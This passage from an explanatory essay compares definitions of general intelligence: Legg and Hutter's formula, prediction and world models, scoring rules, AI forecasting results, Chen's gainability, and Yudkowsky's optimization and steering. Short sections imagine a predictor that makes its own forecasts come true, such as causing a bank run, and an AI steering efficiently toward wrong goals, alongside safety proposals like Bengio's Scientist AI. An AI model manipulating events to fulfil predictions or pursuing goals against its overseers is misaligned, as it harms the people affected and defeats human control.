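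Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They mainly blamed the preference for simple environments, which leaves little room for rich interaction. They wanted environments that respond to the player, involve other agents, and let the player build on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness suspected that the patterns were too random, which suits algorithms better than people.

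The researchers rejected the test's result because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use makes that a legitimate reason to revise a definition. But it also means they relied on the ordinary idea of intelligence to judge a mathematical definition that was supposed to make that idea unnecessary. Legg and Hutter were more willing to accept such a result. They had suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

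The experiment doesn't refute the formula, since Good and Evil ignored the player and the environments were much less varied than those in the definition. None of these tests included a language model. The language-model agent of late 2026 could take such a test, since it can read observations and write actions as text, and it could probably write a program to search for the pattern. A high score would be impressive mainly if the environments were more complex than these.

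### The cost of computation

Two agents that earn the same rewards have the same universal intelligence, even if one runs on a phone and the other needs a data centre. Several definitions Legg and Hutter collected include efficiency. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency is an important aim of AI research, but don't consider it part of intelligence.

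Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts an agent's success for the computation it used. This suits someone who has to pay for the computation, but if the adjustment is a plain division, an agent that achieves a tenth as much with a hundredth of the computation scores ten times higher. A very limited program that uses little computation could then outscore an educated adult. It seems better to report success and computation separately, as people do with a car's speed and fuel consumption.

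### Learning or a lookup table?

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. A lookup table could also score high on universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can come as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the first k rounds, if k is large enough. The table would be far too big to build, and the program would learn nothing.

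Legg and Hutter say that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Yet elsewhere in the paper they write that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience rather than intelligence, which they associate with learning quickly. Their formula doesn't distinguish experience from intelligence. An agent that acts correctly from the first round gets the highest score, whether it reasoned well or its makers supplied the answer.

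Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that an agent with ready-made answers for a fixed range of environments will fail in any environment outside that range. In principle, universal intelligence includes every environment, so this failure lowers the agent's score, but the drop may be very small if the new environment is complicated and therefore has a small weight. The problem is greater for practical tests, which use only a sample of environments. François Chollet, an AI researcher, avoids it by accounting for the knowledge and experience a system starts with.

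### Agents that are part of the world

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment affect each other only by exchanging actions, observations and rewards. Nothing in the environment can damage the agent's memory or slow down its thinking. This is a fair description of a chess engine, since no move on the board can shut down the computer. It is less accurate for a person who gets tired, or for a language-model agent that can delete its own notes or use up the computing budget it needs to finish a task.

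Bennett compares the separation of agent from environment to Descartes's view that mind and body are distinct. A person who solves a sum with pencil and paper does part of the thinking outside the head, so the boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. AIXI is an extreme case of the separation because it is incomputable and considers only computable environments, none of which could contain it.

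Bennett proposes describing thinking as part of the world from the start. An agent learns rules for completing tasks, and the best rules are the "weakest", meaning those that apply to the widest variety of tasks. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rules maximises intelligence under this definition, and argues that the result needs no separate reference machine. But it does require a finite set of basic programs for describing tasks, and a different set might change which rules count as weakest.

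### Where the goals come from

The environment supplies the rewards, so universal intelligence measures success at goals the agent did not set. Legg and Hutter concede that this is artificial. When a person touches something hot, for example, the pain comes from the person's own nervous system, not from the environment. But an agent with full control over its rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the world and rewards the agent. Even then, the score would not depend on whether the agent could choose worthwhile goals for itself, as an educated adult has to.

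It isn't always clear whether a system has a goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), raised this problem with McCarthy's definition, using a thermostat as an example. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on his essay, Sutton answered that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is useful for understanding its behaviour. Whether a system has a goal then depends partly on the observer. A heating engineer may find it useful to say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, while someone who knows the wiring has no need to.

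Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. The weather model is a counterexample, since anyone can check its forecasts, and farmers and pilots rely on them. Rewarding the model for accuracy would give it a score without making it more skilled.

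## Is general intelligence an accurate world model, or the ability to predict outcomes?

The weather model rates much higher if general intelligence means knowing what will happen, whether or not a system acts on that knowledge. People often conflate two versions of this definition. One defines intelligence as having an accurate world model, which depends on the system's internals, and the other defines it as success at predicting outcomes, which depends on the system's record.

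### Who holds which view

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that prediction is the foundation of intelligence. If somebody moved your doorknob an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, which suggests that your brain had predicted where it would be. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he placed more emphasis on the model of the world that the brain learns.

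Other writers are clearer about which version they mean. O'Reilly's *In search of a model for modeling intelligence* develops an idea it credits to the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, that intelligence comes from a model a system can run to work out the consequences of actions without taking them. A bacterium that swims towards food has a very simple model, while people have rich ones that include how other people will react. The essay acknowledges that this is a claim about what happens inside a system, unlike Legg and Hutter's definition.

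The AI researcher Yann LeCun also puts a world model at the centre of his plans for more capable AI. His model would predict a summary of what happens in a video rather than every pixel. For example, it would predict that a car will turn left but ignore how the leaves behind it move. LeCun is willing to give up some outcome prediction for a more useful model, so he evidently doesn't think that having a good world model is the same as being able to predict outcomes.

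According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors by correcting its model or changing the world to match. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) builds on this theory and divides accuracy into trueness (how well a prediction matches the world) and precision (how specific it is). "It will rain somewhere this month" is true but imprecise. The paper argues that accurate prediction is not enough for intelligence unless it helps an organism control its situation.

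Some writers prefer these definitions because they separate thinking from acting. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an online forum post, argues that an agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals but is no less intelligent. Legg and Hutter could reply that the legs belong to the environment. The post reserves "intelligence" for the process that builds and updates an agent's models, mainly by reducing prediction errors. One reader suggested equating intelligence with epistemic rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs. A weak-willed person can be brilliant and still fail at most of their goals, and a system could understand the world well without wanting to change it.

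Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, adds action to both definitions in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He defines intelligence as roughly the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. A weather model would not meet this definition, because it predicts the atmosphere's future but does nothing to influence its own.

### How to score a forecast

One day's weather can't prove an 80% forecast of rain right or wrong, so testing outcome prediction requires a way to grade probabilities. An obvious method is to score a forecaster by the probability it gave to whatever then happened. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%. A forecaster that says 80% averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. One that says 100% scores 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones, which averages 0.80, so this method rewards exaggeration.

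*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example (with 0.68 misprinted as 0.64) to explain why AI developers use logarithms instead. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster gets ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened. The score is always zero or negative, and higher is better.

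| Forecast when the true chance is 80% | Expected payment in proportion to probability | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

For any true chance p, the forecast q with the best expected score is p itself. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p. A scoring rule is proper if your best strategy is to report the probabilities you believe. The Brier score is another proper scoring rule. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the example, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.20.

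Another advantage of the logarithmic score is that it gives the same total whether you predict two outcomes together or one after the other. Suppose you give an 80% chance to a blue sky, and a 90% chance to dry ground if the sky is blue. If you are right about both, your score is ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = ln 0.72, the same as if you had given a 72% chance to "blue and dry". Developers use this score to train language models, which give a probability to each possible next word.

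*If Anyone Builds It* concludes that predictions, unlike goals, have an objective standard, and that two minds with the same information should come to agree as they get better at predicting. But a forecaster's score also depends on how hard the questions are. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every day has an expected score of −0.06. In a city where it rains half the time, a skilled forecaster who says 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, has a lower expected score of −0.33. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, likewise argues that hit rates mean nothing unless you know how hard the questions were. Comparing forecasters therefore requires giving them the same questions.

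Defining general intelligence by prediction requires a list of subjects and a weight for each, in addition to a rule for scoring the predictions. Universal intelligence similarly requires a choice of reference machine.

### AI forecasters against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares its professional forecasters with AI bots, which are typically language models set up to search for news. The questions are about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

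| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus bases these points on the logarithmic score multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the right answer a 61% probability when your opponent gives it 50%. A 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1% against the same opponent.

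The best bots were much better than the rest. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found rough equality between AI systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. This evidence is weaker than Metaculus's because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. On market questions, a system can also do well by staying close to the current market price.

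With a good harness, the language-model agent of late 2026 predicts public events about as well as human specialists, and presumably much better than an ordinary educated adult. But tournament questions need answers that can be checked within months, which excludes most of what people predict. The adult can predict roughly where a dropped cup will land, whether a pan is hot enough, and how a frightened child will react to a stranger. The weather model would predict the weather better than any of them, and the chess engine can estimate its chance of winning from a given position but can't predict anything else.

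### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of force that also applied to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model that could predict planets' positions had also learned something like Newton's laws.

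Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

To test what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, then had it predict the forces at the remaining points. A physicist who saw a few measurements of force would use Newton's law to work out the others, but the model's predictions were poor.

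They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect. The search method was sound, since it recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

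Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. If a network thinks in terms of positions, it should do well on two measures:

- Respecting state: how consistently it gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position.
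- Distinguishing state: how readily it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different positions.

A transformer pretrained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without this pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. The first measure is more informative, because a network can score well on the second just by being erratic, and on the first measure pretraining made almost no difference. Pretraining did help four other types of network respect state, but all four got worse at distinguishing it.

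Yet the trained transformer's top-ranked next move was legal about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks seemed to represent only as much of the board as was needed to predict the next move.

These were small models, each trained on one kind of data. The language-model agent of late 2026 is far larger, and its training data included many explanations of Newton's laws. The experiments therefore show that a model can predict well without an accurate world model, but not how far this applies to the agent.

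### When the better predictor has the worse physics

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance.

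Liu and colleagues instead gave their own transformer exact coordinates and added noise to its training data, so that it learned to recover from its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use and measured how accurately they could read physical quantities from its internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Forces | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
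|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Worse |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Better |

With 100 positions, the model fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it had too little of the curve to fit an ellipse, so it calculated forces instead. The Keplerian version predicted better because small errors affected it less.

The two definitions therefore rank these models in opposite orders. The Keplerian model predicts more accurately, but Liu and colleagues consider the Newtonian one the better world model because it represents the cause of the motion. They call prediction "necessary but not sufficient". They also suggest that only the Newtonian model would work in situations very different from its training data, but they didn't test this.

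Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to predict outcomes can reply that the test was too narrow, because a model that had learned only ellipses would fail on questions about forces, spacecraft and colliding planets. This is a good reply, since the two definitions differ less as the range of questions grows. There is a proof that an agent capable enough across many goals must contain a world model. But every real test is finite, and a system can do well on a finite test for shallow reasons.

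The Keplerian model's picture of the world is also not obviously inaccurate, since planets in these simulations do move in ellipses. Newton's laws themselves get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and physicists need general relativity to correct it. Calling a world model accurate requires specifying what it should be accurate about, so this definition needs a list of subjects too.

A system can have a good world model and still predict outcomes poorly. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but small measurement errors grow so quickly that detailed forecasts are of little use beyond about two weeks. A chess engine has a perfect model of the rules but can't predict which of two nervous players will blunder first.

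### Seeing and doing

A forecasting record has another blind spot, which is the effects of one's own actions. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but on 80% of days when the needle of a barometer is low. If you see a low needle, you should expect rain. If you push the needle down with your finger, the chance of rain is still 30%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference:

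P(rain | needle low) = 0.8, but P(rain | do(needle low)) = 0.3

A forecaster can use a barometer to predict rain accurately without knowing what causes it. Someone who believes that a low barometer reading causes rain can make exactly the same forecasts as someone who knows that low air pressure causes both. Every scoring rule will give them the same score as long as nobody moves the needle.

The difference matters whenever somebody acts on a prediction. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a program may correctly predict that patients who take it are more likely to die. But that prediction doesn't show that doctors should stop prescribing the drug.

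The best argument for preferring a world model that represents causes to a good record of predictions is that the model can answer both what will happen and what would happen if something changed. A weather model based on physics can simulate the effect of removing a forest, whereas one that has only learned patterns from past weather may have no basis for an answer. A language-model agent is somewhere between the two. Its training data describes many experiments, and it can run some of its own, at least on a computer.

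### The dark-room objection

Critics of predictive processing argue that the theory leaves out something important, because people and animals don't behave as if their brains' only aim were to reduce prediction errors. If that were the only aim, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing would ever surprise them.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others reply that a living creature has built-in expectations about its own body. It expects to be fed and warm, so hunger and cold count as prediction errors, and staying in a dark room soon produces many of them. But a freezing person looks for a coat rather than just revising the expectation of being warm. An expectation that a creature defends against the evidence works just like a goal, so this reply still explains the behaviour using goals, but calls them expectations.

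Another reply, from *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction*, is that organisms reduce uncertainty over the long term, and exploring now can prevent worse errors later. This explains why an animal investigates a strange noise. It is less convincing as an explanation of why an animal would leave a room that is certain to stay dark, unless the animal also needs something from outside.

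The objection is more serious for a theory of what drives behaviour than for a definition of intelligence. Sitting in the dark makes your predictions more accurate, but it doesn't improve your ability to predict, just as choosing an easy exam doesn't improve your mathematics. Metaculus avoids the problem by giving every forecaster the same questions.

With this solution, the test gives no credit for choosing what to predict. Kepler spent years on the awkward orbit of Mars, which turned out to be the key to the other planets' orbits. His choice of problem was part of his achievement, but an accuracy score would not include it. Rewarding systems for seeking out surprises doesn't fully solve this, since an agent with that reward can get stuck watching static on a television.

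### An AI that only predicts

Bengio and colleagues see the lack of goals as an advantage. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Researchers could consult it or use it to check whether an AI agent's actions are dangerous.

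*The Scientist AI*, from Bengio's organisation LawZero, argues that agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. LawZero plans to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. This makes sense only if intelligence doesn't require goals. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, all systems with no actions to choose between would be equally intelligent.

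Text records what people say, which isn't always true, so a language model can predict the words of a horoscope well without being able to predict anyone's future. LawZero would therefore transform the training data to separate facts from statements about them. The system could then learn that an astrologer predicted good luck without learning to expect good luck.

A predictor might also learn to make its own forecasts come true. If it announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. This is a more active version of the dark room, because the system makes the world easier to predict instead of understanding it better. LawZero proposes training the system to have no incentive to influence events through its predictions, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance.

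This could make some forecasts less accurate. If the system predicts many deaths from a flood and the town evacuates, the prediction will be wrong because people acted on it. A forecaster that took its own influence into account might be more accurate, but it would also be closer to choosing what happens. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that prediction and action can stay separate, since very good predictions require planning and experiments.

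The Scientist AI would be generally intelligent by either definition in this section if it worked and covered enough subjects. People would still have to decide which questions were worth asking and what to do about the answers.

### Does intelligence include benefiting from predictions?

Chen thinks prediction is most of intelligence but not all of it. He argues that an agent that can't predict what its actions will do can only act at random. He also cites David Gamez, who has proposed a measure of predictive intelligence and points out that many intelligence test questions ask people to predict the next item in a sequence.

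Chen objects that prediction alone doesn't explain what people do or how they benefit. Suppose two people both predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is just prediction, they are equally intelligent, even though only one stays dry. Weather and earthquake forecasting systems would also count as intelligent, and Chen thinks most people would reject that. The umbrella example is not decisive, because the person without one may enjoy walking in the rain, and we can't say who acted more intelligently without knowing what each of them wanted.

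Chen's solution, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction includes quick reactions, such as dodging a truck, and simulating possible futures without outside prompting. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

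In one of his examples, two people foresee a large olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses while they are cheap and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Both made the same prediction, but one thought of a better way to use it. Definitions based on prediction leave out this ability. If asked, a forecaster can give the probability that presses will be in demand, but an accuracy score doesn't measure whether the forecaster would have thought of presses unprompted.

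Chen would test a laundry robot's prediction by asking it to predict the best times to hang the clothes out and bring them in, and its gainability by measuring how wet the clothes were at the end. He gives no rule for combining the two measures. He also says that someone who predicts poorly but thinks of many possible actions can still be highly intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction.

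Gainability also brings goals back into the definition. A system that has all the parts of Chen's hypothesis would choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s | do(a)) × V(s)

where the sum covers the possible results s. P is the system's prediction of what each action would lead to, and V is how much it values each result. This is the standard formula for a rational decision, and V does the same job as reward in Legg and Hutter's definition.

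Chen's version differs from Legg and Hutter's in two ways. The values belong to the system, so a parent who makes a sacrifice for a child can count as benefiting. The benefit must also come from a prediction, so a gambler who wins by luck gets no credit. But letting each system supply its own values makes comparison difficult, because someone who wants very little can easily get all of it. Chen's method for comparing people with AI agents gives them all the same goal, which removes most of the difference from Legg and Hutter's version.

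He concludes that current commercial AI agents are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. The claim that they lack spontaneous prediction is hard to defend for the best forecasting systems. One of the leading entries on ForecastBench breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each, and combines several forecasts into a final answer. Whether AI agents lack gainability depends on who has to benefit. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but the money belongs to the founder, even if the result was more than luck.

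The chess engine meets Chen's definition. It lists the possible moves, predicts what each would lead to, evaluates the resulting positions, and wins as a result. It does this only in chess, but Chen counts better prediction as greater intelligence even within a single domain. His definition covers both prediction and action but doesn't require either to be general.

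## What does AI safety research mean by intelligence?

Chen's definition combines prediction with acting on predictions, and so do several definitions from AI safety research, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm. Yudkowsky defined intelligence in 2008 as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as skill at reasoning about how to reach one's goals. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described it as prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about outcomes the system ranks highly. These writers wanted to work out what a system would do, and Bostrom explains that this kind of intelligence is what matters for that, whether or not the system's behaviour is sensible or moral.

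### Measuring optimization in bits

If you shuffled the letters in a book at random, you would practically never get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Minds can produce outcomes that would be extremely unlikely by chance, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how unlikely. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, all equally likely if nobody interferes, and the agent ranks k of them at least as high as the one it achieved. Then

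optimization power = log₂(N/k)

An agent that reaches one of its four most preferred outcomes out of 1,024, and ranks those four equally, has exerted log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits of optimization power. Random selection would do as well about once in 256 attempts. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that would be at least as good as the one reached.

The number of bits depends on what the agent prefers. The same outcome counts as only 1 bit for an agent that ranks it 512th, and almost nothing for one that ranks it near the bottom. The number also depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the agent. If there was already a 25% chance of getting one of the best four outcomes, reaching one counts as only log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that the baseline could be what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action.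 These baselines are very different for the driver of a moving car, where doing nothing could mean letting go of the wheel and the default could be to continue driving normally.

If you can choose the preferences after seeing the outcome, you can find optimization anywhere. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so you could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to use some of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and the rest to test the resulting predictions. Assuming that a mind is at work has to make the events simpler to describe. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads doesn't make the description simpler.

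One reader of the original post compared two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many. Reaching the highest point is worth the same number of bits in both, but finding it among many hills seems to take more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the same problem may be easy for one mind and hard for another. Another reader thought the number of bits mostly reflected the size of the problem. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, for instance, even a perfect agent can't score more than 10 bits.

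The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and political power, which also help people get unlikely things they want. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is *efficient* optimization. According to LessWrong's summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that went into building the system. A billionaire who hires an architect therefore gets less credit for a beautiful house than someone who designs and builds one cheaply.

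Hanson objected that simple division made little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "very naive". Yudkowsky imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by operations gives both the same score, although the second mind hit a target about a trillion times smaller.

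"Cross-domain" is the part of the definition that makes intelligence general. A chess engine exerts many bits of optimization power on a chessboard and none anywhere else. But the definition has no rule for how many domains are enough or how much each should count. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that no one can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and he offers it as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

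### Prediction and steering

Bostrom defines intelligence as instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from richer ideas of rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be highly intelligent, because he might be excellent at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

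*If Anyone Builds It* reduces intelligence to prediction and steering, and compares it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but they all turn energy into motion. Similarly, on this definition, anything that predicts and steers is intelligent, whatever it is made of. For example, the stock market predicts how well companies will do, and the chess program Stockfish steers the game towards checkmate.

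By this definition, the weather model predicts superbly in one domain but doesn't steer, while the chess engine steers superbly in one domain. The educated adult does both in a huge range of situations, though rarely as well as the specialists. The language-model agent also does both, across a wide range of situations it can reach through a computer. The definition can't rank the four because it doesn't specify how to weigh prediction against steering, or breadth against skill.

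The main reason for separating prediction from steering is that the two skills behave differently as a mind improves. Excellent predictors tend to agree because they are predicting the same reality, but two excellent steerers may pursue opposite goals, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. As with the two people and the umbrella, you can't judge how well someone steers without knowing their goal.

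Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power may automatically correct an AI's mistakes in prediction, but if the AI is steering towards the wrong destination, the same improvements will help it get there.

The contrast is a little oversimplified for minds with limited resources, because they have to decide which questions are worth the effort, and that depends on what they or their makers care about. Two excellent predictors would agree on any question that both had studied, but one might know a great deal about hurricanes and the other about bond prices.

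### The theorem behind the distinction

Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is that if an agent can rank any set of gambles, and the ranking meets a few conditions, then there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average of u weighted by probability, as in the formula for Chen's definition). One condition is that the agent's preferences aren't circular. Someone who would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple can end up with the same apple and three fewer pennies.

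*If Anyone Builds It* concludes that any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. We can grade the beliefs for accuracy, but the utility function could be almost anything.

Aesop's fox illustrates the inefficient case. After failing to reach some grapes, it decides that they were probably sour, letting a failure of steering distort a prediction. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny payment and the fox refuses. The fox should either have paid or, if it didn't want the grapes, not have wasted energy jumping for them.

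However, the theorem does not fully support this argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and Leonard Savage later derived both beliefs and utilities from an agent's preferences. Neither result shows that the beliefs are accurate. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one might assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts entirely at random. Describing a system's behaviour in terms of beliefs and utilities therefore does not show that it understands anything.

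Yudkowsky and Soares think prediction and steering are not separate parts of a mind, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise. A physicist who wants better predictions may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. This is why they have doubts about an AI that only predicts.

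Good predictions take planning, but the predictor doesn't have to do all of it. People planned the satellites and weather stations that supply the weather model's data, and they chose the equations it solves. A system that had to make discoveries without such help would have to do much more of the steering itself.

### Does steering require prediction?

Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently general agent can't succeed at its goals just by learning good reactions to different situations, and needs an internal model that can predict the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

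The environment has a finite number of states. The probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can always see which state it is in, can eventually get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose its actions at random. Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

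The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and an ideal agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that you can then work out the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

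√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it maintains its success rate at large enough depths.

The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a robot might have a lever that opens a door 30% of the time. The robot can press a green button and then try to have the door open at most r times in ten pulls, or press a red button and try to have it open more than r times. When r is 2, an ideal robot presses red, because the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice. When r is 3, it presses green, because the door has a 65% chance of opening at most three times. The switch at 3 out of 10 shows that the lever works roughly 30% of the time. More pulls give a more precise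 estimate. A less competent robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less certain.

The proof doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. A robot that can pull one of two levers once to open a door needs to know which lever is more likely to work, but not whether it works 40% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent don't usefully narrow down these probabilities. Agents that look further ahead can still be ignorant of rare events, because these events have little effect on their success.

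One experiment tested agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that sometimes act at random, as long as δ is below ½. At ½ or above, an agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also extended the proof to agents that can't see exactly which state they are in. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same, because the best strategy for the test goals is to wander at random after the first choice, so the agent only has to know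 which goal is more likely to succeed. If the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true states, the agent may not need to know how the world works. Cifuentes suggests that penalties for taking too long could also make the theorem fail.

These results connect success at goals with predicting the effects of actions, which a forecasting record doesn't test. The recovered model gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a certain action, so an agent that thought pushing a barometer's needle would change the weather would fail some of the goals. But the model contains only these probabilities. It needn't represent causes such as gravity, so an agent that had learned Kepler's ellipses might meet the conditions as well as one that had learned Newton's laws. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

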